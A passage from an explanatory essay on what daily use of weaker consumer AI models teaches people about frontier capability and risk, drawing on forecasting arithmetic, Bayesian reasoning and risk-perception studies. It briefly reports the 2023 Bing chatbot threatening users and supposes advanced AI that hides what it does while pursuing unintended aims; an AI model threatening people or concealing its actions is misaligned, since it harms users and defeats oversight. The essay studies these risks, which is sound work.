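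It also fails when growth speeds up, because the free model's progress over the past year reflects the frontier's progress a year earlier. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) suggests that growth may be speeding up, though it reports that the cause is uncertain. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, which is only a guess, an eightfold lead would become about 52-fold (8^1.9), even with the same lag. Outsiders also can't fully check the rate of progress inside a company. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

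Even specialists misjudge the growth rate. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at the same nonprofit, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20, but Cotra guessed higher in case growth was speeding up. By early March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative, but warned that the new model's true horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

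### What the factor leaves out

The growth rate seems fairly robust to how one analyses the data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed doubling times by less than 10%. But because growth is exponential, a small change in doubling time has a large effect over a year. If the 89-day figure were off by 10% in either direction, the one-year lead could be anything from 13-fold to 24-fold.

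A bigger problem is that the factor applies mainly to self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, in software, machine learning and computer security. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check. The same factor can also represent a larger or smaller step in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

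Naam (2026) goes further, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmark trend badly overstates what AI can do in real work. Extrapolating that trend gives a frontier horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability in September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes implied by OpenAI's data on its own research work.

If the benchmark exaggerates every model's horizon by the same factor, the ratio between the free model and the frontier model is still right. Naam also claims that the horizon inside OpenAI grew dramatically more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, which matters more here because slower growth shrinks the frontier model's lead. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so both sets of figures could be roughly right about different kinds of work. A free user who thinks the best AI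 is only somewhat better than the free model at running an office may be closer to the truth than someone who relies on the benchmark, but still be very wrong about how much better it is at mathematics.

### Fifty good conversations

The second model concerns risk. Suppose a user initially believes there is a 10% chance that advanced AI systems will be dangerous, and a weaker AI model behaves well with probability 0.95 if they will be and 0.99 if they won't. The user then has one good conversation with the weaker model.

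Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, danger gets a weight of 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 and safety gets 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891. Danger's share of the total is about 9.6%, barely below the initial 10%, because the user expected good behaviour whether or not the danger was real. Bad behaviour would have been five times as likely if the danger were real, so one bad conversation would have raised the belief to about 36%.

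The effect of fifty good conversations depends on whether the user treats them as independent. If so, the chance of fifty in a row is 0.95^50, or about 8%, if advanced AI will be dangerous, and 0.99^50, or about 61%, if it won't. The user's belief that advanced AI will be dangerous then falls to about 1.4%. On this reasoning, a couple of months of pleasant use would nearly eliminate the user's worry about advanced AI.

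It is a mistake to treat the fifty conversations as independent, because the same trained model produced them all. Suppose training either yields a consistently well-behaved model or doesn't, and 0.95 and 0.99 are the chances that it does. The first good conversation with such a model then provides all the evidence. The other 49 reflect the same training outcome, so the belief stays at 9.6% however many follow.

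Real conversations are a little less repetitive than this, since a model that is fine with recipes might misbehave when given access to a bank account. Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb that *n* observations with correlation *r* count as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. It was designed for averages, so it is only a rough guide here. At a correlation of 0.9, the fifty conversations count as 1.1 independent ones. At 0.5, they count as about two, and the belief falls only to 9.3%.

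Asking other users doesn't help Ruth much in judging how training turns out. Her colleagues may all have had good experiences, but they were using the same model, GPT-6 Luna. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users but only a handful of models, so all that use provides only a handful of cases. That many users are much better than one at finding rare misbehaviour, but almost everyone else then learns of it from the news. How people judge rare events from their own experience is a separate problem with its own research.

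### Dangers that appear only above a threshold

The probabilities of 0.95 and 0.99 apply only if a weaker model is slightly more likely to misbehave when advanced AI is going to be dangerous. For some dangers this is false. Suppose an AI would do serious harm only once it could work unattended for weeks and hide what it was doing. A model that loses track of its task after an hour can't do such harm, whatever its successors will do. Its good behaviour is then equally likely whether or not advanced AI will be dangerous, so the belief stays at 10% after one good conversation or a million, even if the conversations are independent.

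A sensible user might not know which kind of danger to expect. Suppose the 10% consists of 5% for dangers that would show signs in weak models and 5% for dangers that appear only above a threshold. Even if the user could have fifty independent good experiences, the first part would fall to about 0.7%, while the second would rise slightly, to 5.2%, because the probabilities must add up to 100%. The total would be 5.9%, and further good experiences could not bring it below about 5.3%, because experience with weak models can't test for dangers that appear only above the threshold.

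Defenders of release can fairly answer that many dangers grow gradually. Convincing fake news is one, and people who read text from a mid-sized version of GPT-2 had a good idea of what the full model could write. For such dangers, using a weaker model does provide a warning. But users can't tell from the good behaviour of today's consumer models which dangers are gradual.

A user also can't tell how close the frontier is to a dangerous level of capability. Even if they know it is 8 or 17 times ahead, nobody knows where the dangerous level falls on that scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, argues that AI has no unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same increase anywhere on its scale. A small gain on a benchmark can therefore be a huge gain in capability, or the reverse.

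Professional testers have a similar problem. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It needed other evidence, including some from Anthropic, to judge that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

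### Errors and two kinds of fear

Many people notice a weaker model's mistakes, which can increase their fear of unreliable AI and reduce their fear of powerful AI. The first is the fear that AI will fail at work people trust it with, as when hospital software gets a dose wrong. The second is the fear that AI will succeed at something harmful, because a criminal asked it to or because it pursues aims its makers never intended.

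Suppose Ruth thought each danger had a one-in-four chance of being real before her chatbot told her the wrong date for the public holiday. She thinks the chance of such an error is 60% if AI will prove dangerously unreliable and 40% if it won't. She puts the chance at 30% if AI will soon be dangerously powerful and 50% if it won't. By Bayes' rule, the error raises her belief in the first danger to one in three and lowers her belief in the second to one in six.

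The two still add up to a half, so her overall worry might not change, but she would now care more about testing hospital software and less about rules for frontier laboratories. A weak public model could therefore increase support for regulation, but not the kind that people worried about powerful AI have in mind.

Her second inference is shakier, because strong systems also make visible mistakes. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting several hours but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve running trained models (inference). In the June tests, Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no previously tested public model had solved, but METR saw it occasionally misread detailed instructions. If powerful and weak systems are about equally likely to make a given mistake, the mistake is not evidence that AI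 is weak. A system that can work for hours but sometimes misreads its instructions is a reason to hold both fears.

### When exposure informs, misleads or does nothing

People can learn about frontier capability from a consumer model if they give it tasks near the limit of its ability, see more than one generation of it, and know roughly how far it lags behind the frontier. They can learn about risk from it if the danger is gradual and shows up in the kinds of tasks they use AI for. These conditions fit a programmer who works with AI every day much better than they fit Ruth.

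Most everyday use of a weaker model should change a user's beliefs about AI risk very little. Luna is about equally likely to write a good letter whether the best AI is twice or fifty times as capable, and about equally likely to answer politely whether or not AI becomes dangerous above some threshold. A user who recognised this would hold the same beliefs after a year of daily use. In a survey, that might look like a failure to learn, even though it is the correct response to the evidence.

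Using a weaker model misleads people when they draw conclusions it doesn't support. If they forget that widely released models lag behind the most advanced ones, they underestimate what the most advanced models can do. If they count each pleasant conversation as separate evidence, they become too confident that advanced AI will be safe. If they take a model's errors as proof that AI is weak, they fear powerful AI less, but their fear of unreliable AI may grow, so their overall concern could rise or fall.

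People could correct the mistake about capability without using a frontier model, since anyone who knows the lag and the growth rate can estimate the lead, and this is a reason to publish both. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly argues that the public needs to understand how the most capable systems are developing inside the laboratories. It is harder to inform people about dangers that begin above a threshold, because a company can't publish a threshold it doesn't know.

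## How experience changes perceived risk in other hazards

A careful user of a weak AI model would change few beliefs about risk after a year of pleasant conversations, but ordinary people may not reason so carefully. For half a century, psychologists have studied how people judge danger, mostly from hazards other than AI, and their findings support several different predictions about AI. Familiarity could make people less afraid, or a long run of safe use could lead them to underestimate the chance of a rare disaster. A visible failure could frighten them. They could also interpret whatever happens according to views they already held.

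### Familiarity and dread

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published ratings of 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power, by 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation. They scored each hazard on nine characteristics, such as how new the risk is, whether people take it on voluntarily, and whether it kills people one at a time or many at once. Two dimensions, how unknown and how dreaded a risk is, accounted for most of the differences. Unknown risks are new and slow to take effect, and neither scientists nor the people exposed understand them well. Dreaded risks are potentially catastrophic, likely to kill, and frightening at a gut level. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) presented such research as a way to anticipate how the public will respond to a hazard.

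*What makes risk acceptable?* (2016) offers a rough test of whether fear of a technology comes mainly from the unknown, in which case it should fade as the technology ages. In 2013, Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated a 1978 study of 30 hazards with 75 Americans from an online labour market. Nuclear power stood out as both unknown and dreaded in 1978, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth on the unknown dimension. People still rated it the second-riskiest hazard, after handguns, and gave it the highest score for gut-level dread. The risk ranking of the 30 hazards had hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.83 between the two studies.

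So a technology can remain frightening after it becomes familiar. The comparison is rough, though, because both samples were small and many of the items became less dangerous in the meantime. Most people also know nuclear power from the news rather than from direct experience.

Personal use might matter more than age. The 2013 participants gave nuclear power a risk score of 64 and medical X-rays a score of 20, though both involve radiation. In *The perception gap*, Slovic (2012) notes that surveys consistently show this pattern, while most radiation experts worry less than the public about nuclear power and more about X-rays. The pattern doesn't establish that people accept X-rays because they have had them, since the public also sees little risk in radon, a natural radioactive gas that hardly anyone has knowingly encountered. Slovic points to other influences on what people accept, such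 as trust.

Vaccination fits less well with the idea that using a technology makes people less afraid of it. Nearly everyone has had a vaccine, and vaccines became safer and more effective after 1978. Yet Fox-Glassman and Weber report that vaccines moved up on both dread and unknown risk, though they warn that their samples are too small to measure such shifts precisely. They suspect that loud public argument caused the rise. If they are right, what people heard about vaccines affected their perception of the risk more than their own uneventful injections did.

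A failed replication bears on the last step of the consequence link, from beliefs about risk to demands on government. In 1978, the riskier people thought something was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in two groups of participants. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item, but on average they wanted that risk left about where it was. This average can hide sharp disagreement between people who want guns to be ten times safer and people who would accept ten times the danger. Still, the failed replication is a reason to doubt that raising people's estimate of a risk will reliably make them want it reduced.

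A free chatbot has few of the features that make people dread a hazard. People choose to use it, and its mistakes usually affect one person at a time. This makes it more like the home appliances, which scored 19 for risk on the list. The dangers people associate with the most advanced AI are closer to those of nuclear power. If people think of chatbots and advanced AI as the same technology, everyday use of chatbots might reduce their dread of both. But it might not, since nuclear power kept its catastrophic image through 35 years of growing familiarity.

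### Rare events that experience hides

People can learn the odds of something by reading them or by experiencing the outcomes one at a time. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared the two with 100 students in Haifa. Half read a description of each gamble. The other half saw two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, then chose one to play for real money.

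In one problem, the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across all six problems, the share choosing the better option differed between the groups by an average of 36 percentage points, and each difference was in the direction expected if experience makes people give rare events too little weight.

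The main reason is that the median student made only 15 presses in total, or about seven per button. If a button has a 10% chance of a loss on each press, a student who presses it seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. All 12 students who saw the 32-point loss less often than its true odds implied took the gamble, compared with only 6 of the other 13. Students also gave more weight to recent outcomes. The second half of a student's presses predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

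The basic finding has held up well, but the original study made the gap look larger than it usually is. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. The average gap was 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when one of the options was certain, and it nearly disappeared on one measure when both were risky. Restricting a technology like AI can also do harm. If people see both regulation and the lack of it as gambles, results from choices with a certain option may exaggerate how much experience changes their views.

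Researchers still disagree about the cause of this gap. Fox and Hadar suggested in 2006 that people haven't seen the rare event often enough, so the error comes from their sample rather than their judgement. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even without this sampling problem. Wulff and colleagues found some support for both explanations, since small samples explained more of the gap than any other factor, but some of it remained without them. Klingebiel and Zhu offer another explanation, that people respond to how confident the evidence allows them to be, and a few draws allow less confidence than a stated probability. Publishing the true rate of an AI failure should largely correct the problem if bad samples are the only cause, but it will help less if people also discount rare events they know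 about.

People who have read the odds of a rare loss may still soon give it less weight as they gain experience. In related experiments, people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of losing 20, and saw the result each time. They tended to accept the certain loss at first, but came to prefer the gamble within about five rounds. Someone who reads a warning about AI and then uses it every day without trouble could likewise come to take the warning less seriously.

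The numbers for chatbots are much more extreme than those in the laboratory. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 goes seriously wrong. A person who has had 1,000 conversations has a 90% chance of never having seen one go this wrong. But if each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users has one conversation a week, it happens to 120,000 people every week. So most of the public can find the product harmless even while the news carries many true stories about harm.

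People who learn the odds from experience can miss rare successes too. When students chose between a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3 points, 64% of those who read the odds chose the bigger prize, compared with only 12% of those who sampled the outcomes. Everyday use of AI could lower Ruth's estimates of both what it can do and how badly it can go wrong, for the same statistical reason.

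An important limit of the analogy is that users of a consumer model are not sampling the frontier model. The students, by contrast, pressed the same button they would later play, so more presses would eventually have shown them the loss.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that near misses often reassure people. Students, NASA staff and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Their ratings were similar after a near miss and a success, but clearly different after a failure.

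In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data about failures, but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. People who become less concerned can therefore act differently even if their beliefs about the risk stay the same.

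Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, extended the idea to storms. Later hurricane experiments gave similar results, except that people who learned of a near miss with visibly bad consequences did not relax in the same way. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) argue that the effect depends on how people interpret the event. A storm that turns away at the last minute looks like proof that the house is safe, but if it drops a tree beside the bedroom window, the owner is more likely to think about what nearly happened.

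Most people seem to find near misses reassuring unless something prompts them to see a warning. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, describes the research as "unequivocal" in showing that near misses reassure far more often than they alarm. It adds that safety professionals are almost the only people who routinely see near misses as warnings before an accident has happened.

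Leaders may be able to change this. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes an analysis of problems during NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. The agency recognised more near misses when its leaders stressed safety and the project's importance. The study compared periods within one organisation, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the result. Unlike the public, NASA also employs people to investigate anomalies.

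The Bing chatbot's threats in 2023 seem like the kind of near miss that reassures people, because they left no visible damage. People who laughed them off reacted much as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did. But the event may not have been a near miss. A hurricane that changes course could have destroyed the town, whereas a chatbot with no means to carry out a threat probably couldn't have hurt anyone that day. The threats were evidence about how its developers had trained it, which is harder to see than storm damage.

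### False alarms

The best-known evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore warnings comes from tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used data on United States tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare areas with different shares of false past warnings, adjusting for other differences with a statistical model. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, a fairly typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

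Casualties are a more convincing measure than questionnaire answers, but they don't show what people were thinking, so the study can't establish that people died because they had stopped believing the warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) looked for this effect more directly in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, with surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people reported taking shelter, and it did not correlate with their impressions of how often warnings were false. However, people may overreport taking shelter.

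Warnings about AI models take longer to check than tornado warnings, which cover a short period after which everyone knows whether a tornado came. An AI warning has no such deadline, so people may count it as a false alarm too early. The tornado research suggests that this could be harmful, but the two studies disagree about whether ordinary people keep track of false alarms.

### Getting used to change, and underestimating it

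People who use each new free model as it appears may stop noticing that anything has changed. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) found something similar with the weather in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*. They used more than two billion Twitter posts to see when people in the United States talked about the weather. Unusual temperatures prompted more posts about it, but the increase was much smaller if the same place had had similar temperatures in recent years. People seemed to judge what was normal mainly by the weather of two to eight years earlier.

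Extreme temperatures continued to make people's posts more negative after they had stopped commenting on the weather, which suggests that people had got used to the temperatures but disliked them just as much. Similarly, if the public stops talking about AI, that may not mean people have adapted to it.

The time span can't carry over to AI. ChatGPT is only four years old, so if people compared AI with what they remembered from five years ago, every chatbot would still astonish them. Either their expectations adjust much faster for products they use every day, or they never paid much attention to what the products could do. Twitter users are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, and their posts show only what they thought worth mentioning.

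Even people who notice growth tend to project it badly. Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of exponential growth*, asked people to continue series of numbers. One was an index of pollution that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. Each value is about 2.7 times the last, so five years later the index should be around 22,000. People guessed far too low, and it was not unusual for two thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the right answer. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor daily experience with growing quantities improved their guesses.

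Participants made larger errors when growth was faster, which suggests that people could make even larger errors in predicting AI progress. At the rate METR measured for models since 2023, time horizons grow about sevenfold a year, much faster than the imaginary pollution. The participants also had the numbers in front of them, which most chatbot users don't. However, the puzzle had a correct answer only because the growth was certain to continue, and no one can be sure that AI's growth will.

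Later results on correcting the mistake were more encouraging. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies run in the United States in March 2020. Participants tended to think that cases grew by a constant number each day. Instructions to avoid this error raised both their estimates of the virus's growth and their support for social distancing. This is good evidence that a belief about speed can change what people want from government. But people already agreed that more infections were worse, whereas those who learn that AI is improving faster than they thought may be alarmed or may look forward to better medicine.

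### When prior outlook decides

These findings describe the average person, but exposure could push people in opposite directions. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2009) showed this in *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*. Most Americans then knew little about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Polls had found that the few who said they knew a lot were more likely to think its benefits outweighed its risks. Some researchers inferred that the public would view it more favorably as knowledge spread.

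The study tested this by giving some people a short, balanced account of possible benefits and risks and giving others no such information. Among those who read the account, people with individualistic and hierarchical values, who tend to trust commerce and established authority, became more positive, while people with egalitarian and communal values became more negative. The account did not make people more favourable overall.

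Researchers had misread the earlier polls because of a selection effect. People who already liked new technology had sought out information about this one, so knowledge and approval went together even though knowledge had not caused the approval. Comparing AI users with non-users risks the same error.

The experiment is a weaker guide to what happens when people use a product, because its participants read about nanotechnology and formed opinions about something they couldn't see. A person who uses AI at work gets constant feedback on whether it is useful, so their general outlook has less influence on their opinion of it. Use provides little feedback on remote questions such as catastrophic risk, so outlook can influence those opinions as much as it did opinions of nanotechnology. Using chatbots may well bring people's opinions of them closer together while their opinions on AI catastrophe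 move apart.

### Riding in self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are a closer comparison than storms or reactors, because the public meets a real automated system with limited abilities. In *Public attitude toward self-driving vehicles on public roads*, Liu and Xu (2020) surveyed people before and after a ride in a self-driving car. The ride made people more positive if they had started out ambivalent. This fits the idea that familiarity lowers fear, but it also suggests that the effect depends on prior attitudes.

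Studies that survey people before and after a ride in a self-driving car have weaknesses. People who agree to ride are probably less afraid of the car than those who refuse. They also answer the second questionnaire soon after a novel experience, so their answers may not reflect how they will feel in a year.

Even if the change lasts, a smooth ride is a poor reason for it. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that self-driving cars would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers. A five-mile trip does show whether the car brakes gently and stops at red lights, which a nervous passenger may have doubted. But it provides almost no evidence about fatal crashes, so it shouldn't reassure the passenger about them.

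People who have never ridden in a self-driving car respond to the news. AAA, the American motoring association, found that the share of US drivers who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, the month after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A single death is little evidence about a whole technology, but this one was visible and involved a machine that most people did not understand. By early 2025 the share had fallen to 61%. The polls can't show how much of that decline came from riding in the cars and how much from hearing less about crashes.

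Reassurance is more reasonable with a self-driving taxi than with a free chatbot. The car that carries a passenger safely is the same kind of car that might one day crash, so each trip provides at least a little relevant evidence. Ruth's well-written letters are an even poorer reason to relax about advanced AI, because it is a different system from her chatbot.

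## Experiments in which people used or were managed by AI

People who choose to use ChatGPT may have been less afraid of AI to begin with. Researchers can remove this selection effect by assigning people at random to use AI or not. With enough participants, the two groups start with similar opinions on average, so a later difference between them probably comes from the use itself. Few researchers have done this and then asked about the dangers of AI. Most of those who have did so in 2023, with models much weaker than today's free ones.

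### Half an hour with ChatGPT

For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) ran an experiment in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK who already had ChatGPT accounts. They encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT for three office-style tasks and told the other 537 to do them without it. Participants first improved a rude, badly spelled email about a dispute at work. They then judged how persuasive two opposing texts about universal basic income were, and finally answered three questions about a difficult passage adapted from a law school admission test. The whole survey typically took about 28 minutes.

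Everyone then answered the same questions about AI. The researchers had predicted that the ChatGPT group would be more afraid for their jobs and more negative about AI, but both predictions were wrong. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement or, for the two statements about jobs, thought it likely to come true within five years. The 95% intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

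| Statement | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8 | 38.6 | −10.2 | −16.3 to −4.1 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6 | 58.3 | −8.3 | −14.2 to −2.4 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7 | 70.5 | +8.8 | +3.1 to +14.5 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9 | 56.4 | +7.5 | +1.4 to +13.6 |
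| A machine or software will replace me in my job | 19.1 | 16.4 | −2.7 | −7.4 to +2.0 |
| I will lose my job to someone better with technology | 9.2 | 9.4 | +0.2 | −3.3 to +3.7 |

The fall in perceived threat is large for half an hour's work, though most of the ChatGPT group still wanted the government to limit some forms of AI. The true effect may well be smaller than ten points. An experiment of this size can reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more on such a question, and small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it. But all four general attitudes moved in AI's favour, and the researchers had predicted the opposite, so they are unlikely to have gone looking for this result.

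Not everyone followed the instructions. *No Great Equalizer* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2023), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that between two thirds and three quarters of the ChatGPT group used ChatGPT on any given task, as did 6% to 8% of the other group. Actual use therefore differed between the groups by about 65 percentage points. If the whole effect came from using ChatGPT, then using it lowered the share who saw a threat to humanity by about 16 points (10.2 divided by 0.65) among people who followed the instructions.

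Some of the effect may have come from the instructions instead. The researchers warned the comparison group that they could be excluded from the survey for using AI. That group spent a median of nearly five minutes on the basic income texts, compared with just over two in the ChatGPT group. Doing a dull task by hand, knowing that a forbidden tool would have halved the time, might change how someone feels about that tool for reasons that have little to do with the danger of AI.

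On the law school questions, the ChatGPT group's median mark was 3.7 out of 5, compared with 1.7 in the other group. The vast majority of those who used ChatGPT rated it useful or very useful, which counts against an explanation the researchers considered, that people's job fears had stayed flat because ChatGPT had disappointed them.

### Who changed their minds

Job fears were flat on average, but this may reflect opposite changes in different groups. Among women, the share who expected to lose their job to someone better with technology was 13% without ChatGPT and 7% with it, while among men it was 8% and 10%. Among people without a university degree, the share rose from about 6% to 14%. But the experiment included only 213 people without a degree, so this is roughly the difference between six worried people and fifteen, which is too small to support a general conclusion.

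Perceived threat to humanity fell by about the same amount among men and women. It fell 16 points among people outside professional and managerial jobs and 6 points among people in them, which narrowed the gap between the two groups from 14 points to about 3. The difference between the two declines could be due to chance.

The participants were not typical of the public. When the polling company YouGov was recruiting them in the spring of 2023, 82% of the 34,211 people it asked had never used ChatGPT. About two thirds of the final sample were men, and nearly four in five had degrees. But few were experts. Only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% had an account but never used it. Among participants who were not weekly users, perceived threat still fell by ten points.

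The paper does not name the model. Free accounts at that time ran on GPT-3.5, while paying subscribers could also use the stronger GPT-4. About five in six of the account holders YouGov surveyed had free accounts, so most participants probably formed their impression from a model that was clearly weaker than the best one on sale. Karpathy later complained that people who judge AI in roughly this way think too little of it, but these participants came away thinking better of it.

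Using ChatGPT also changed what people wanted from government, though the results don't fully support either side of the dispute. The ChatGPT group was less supportive of limiting AI, but its support for government-provided training was 0.21 points higher on a five-point scale. Its members also placed themselves slightly further to the political left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people expected to gain from AI themselves but saw that others might lose out. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested separately.

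A defender of iterative deployment could say that release should produce this kind of adjustment, since people tried the technology and then wanted help for workers. A critic could reply that they also became less willing to restrict it. The evidence that they wanted this help is a little weaker than it looked in 2024. The abstract of the published version, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2025), mentions more support for "activating" policies, such as retraining, while the earlier abstract claimed a general shift towards progressive social policy. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), a summary of the published study, still reports that the ChatGPT group felt more positive about AI and was less likely to want government restrictions.

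### What was left two weeks later

Haslberger and colleagues asked their questions minutes after the tasks and did not follow up later. A ten-point fall that lasted only a few hours would matter little for politics. An experiment from a few months earlier gives some idea of how long such impressions last.

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 experienced professionals with college degrees, including marketers, grant writers and managers, through the online survey platform Prolific in January and February 2023. Each participant got two writing tasks from their own line of work, such as a press release or a delicate email.

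Between the two tasks, half of the participants signed up for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and were allowed to use it on the second task. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience.

Four in five people in the ChatGPT group used it. They finished faster and got better marks. They also became both more worried and more excited about what AI would do to their occupations, and slightly more optimistic on balance. Pollsters would have reached opposite conclusions about whether ChatGPT frightens people depending on whether they asked only about worry or only about excitement.

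When Noy and Zhang surveyed the participants again after two weeks and after two months, the differences in worry, excitement and optimism had disappeared. They concluded that the differences were short-lived reactions to a first encounter, which is plausible because 68% of the ChatGPT group had never used it before.

People's feelings about AI went back to normal, but the difference in use lasted much longer. After two months, 42% of the people who had received ChatGPT in the experiment had used it at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the others.

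This doesn't show that continued use has no effect on worry. During the experiment, the share of people using ChatGPT differed between the two groups by at least 60 percentage points, but two months later it differed by only 15. If using ChatGPT every week made people more worried, the difference in worry between the groups would by then have shrunk to about a quarter of its size, and it could easily go undetected in a survey of fewer than 400 people. GPT-4 also came out during the follow-up period, so both groups were hearing a great deal about AI.

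The two experiments may have found different effects on worry about jobs because they asked about different things. Noy and Zhang found that people's concern about their occupation rose, while Haslberger and colleagues found no change in how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs. A grant writer who has just watched ChatGPT draft a grant application may worry about grant writing and still expect to be employed in five years. Noy and Zhang's participants had also just seen AI do their own kind of work, most of them for the first time.

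### Working for an algorithm

Many people encounter AI through the decisions it makes about them. A field experiment that began in February 2023 tested whether this changes their politics. It ran on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid jobs, and 1,502 American workers completed all three surveys.

The first survey asked, among other things, whether an algorithm should replace human officials in decisions such as where to send police patrols, whom to release on parole and who gets food stamps. It also offered the workers another job, either one that paid $1 or a more attractive one that paid $3 and supposedly suited people who could see the bigger picture. Three days later, each worker learned which job they had got. The researchers told some that an algorithm had decided and others that a named staff member had. In fact, the researchers had assigned both the jobs and these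 explanations at random, and both jobs involved reading and rating the same kind of comments.

In the algorithm group, 73% of workers later remembered that an algorithm had assigned them, compared with 10% of the group with a human boss. The algorithm group was also less satisfied with the assignment and put less effort into the job. Some in that group who had missed out on the better job complained that an algorithm couldn't know what they were capable of, though workers with a human boss made much the same complaint about the human.

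Four to seven days after the job, a seemingly unrelated employer asked the workers again about algorithms in government. Having had an algorithm as a boss made no detectable difference to their answers, whether it had given them the good job or the bad one. The estimates ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 on the researchers' index of support, and the 95% interval around the largest extends only to about 0.025. The workers' views had not changed immediately after the job either, so there was no early effect to fade.

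The same experiment also tested the effect of reading about AI. The comments workers rated were about either AI or, for comparison, fashion. Some workers got eight expert comments on AI that were nearly all favourable, for instance about its accuracy, and others got eight that were nearly all critical, for instance about racial discrimination. Workers who read the favourable comments were more supportive of algorithms in government days later, by about 0.044 on the index. This shift is small, but well above any effect that having an algorithmic boss could plausibly have had.

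The shift was bigger on some questions. Favourable comments raised support by 12 percentage points for letting AI decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and critical comments lowered it by 8. Views on parole hardly moved. Initially sceptical workers became more favourable after reading favourable comments, and initial supporters became less favourable after reading critical ones. In the nanotechnology experiment, by contrast, the same information moved the opinions of people with different values further apart.

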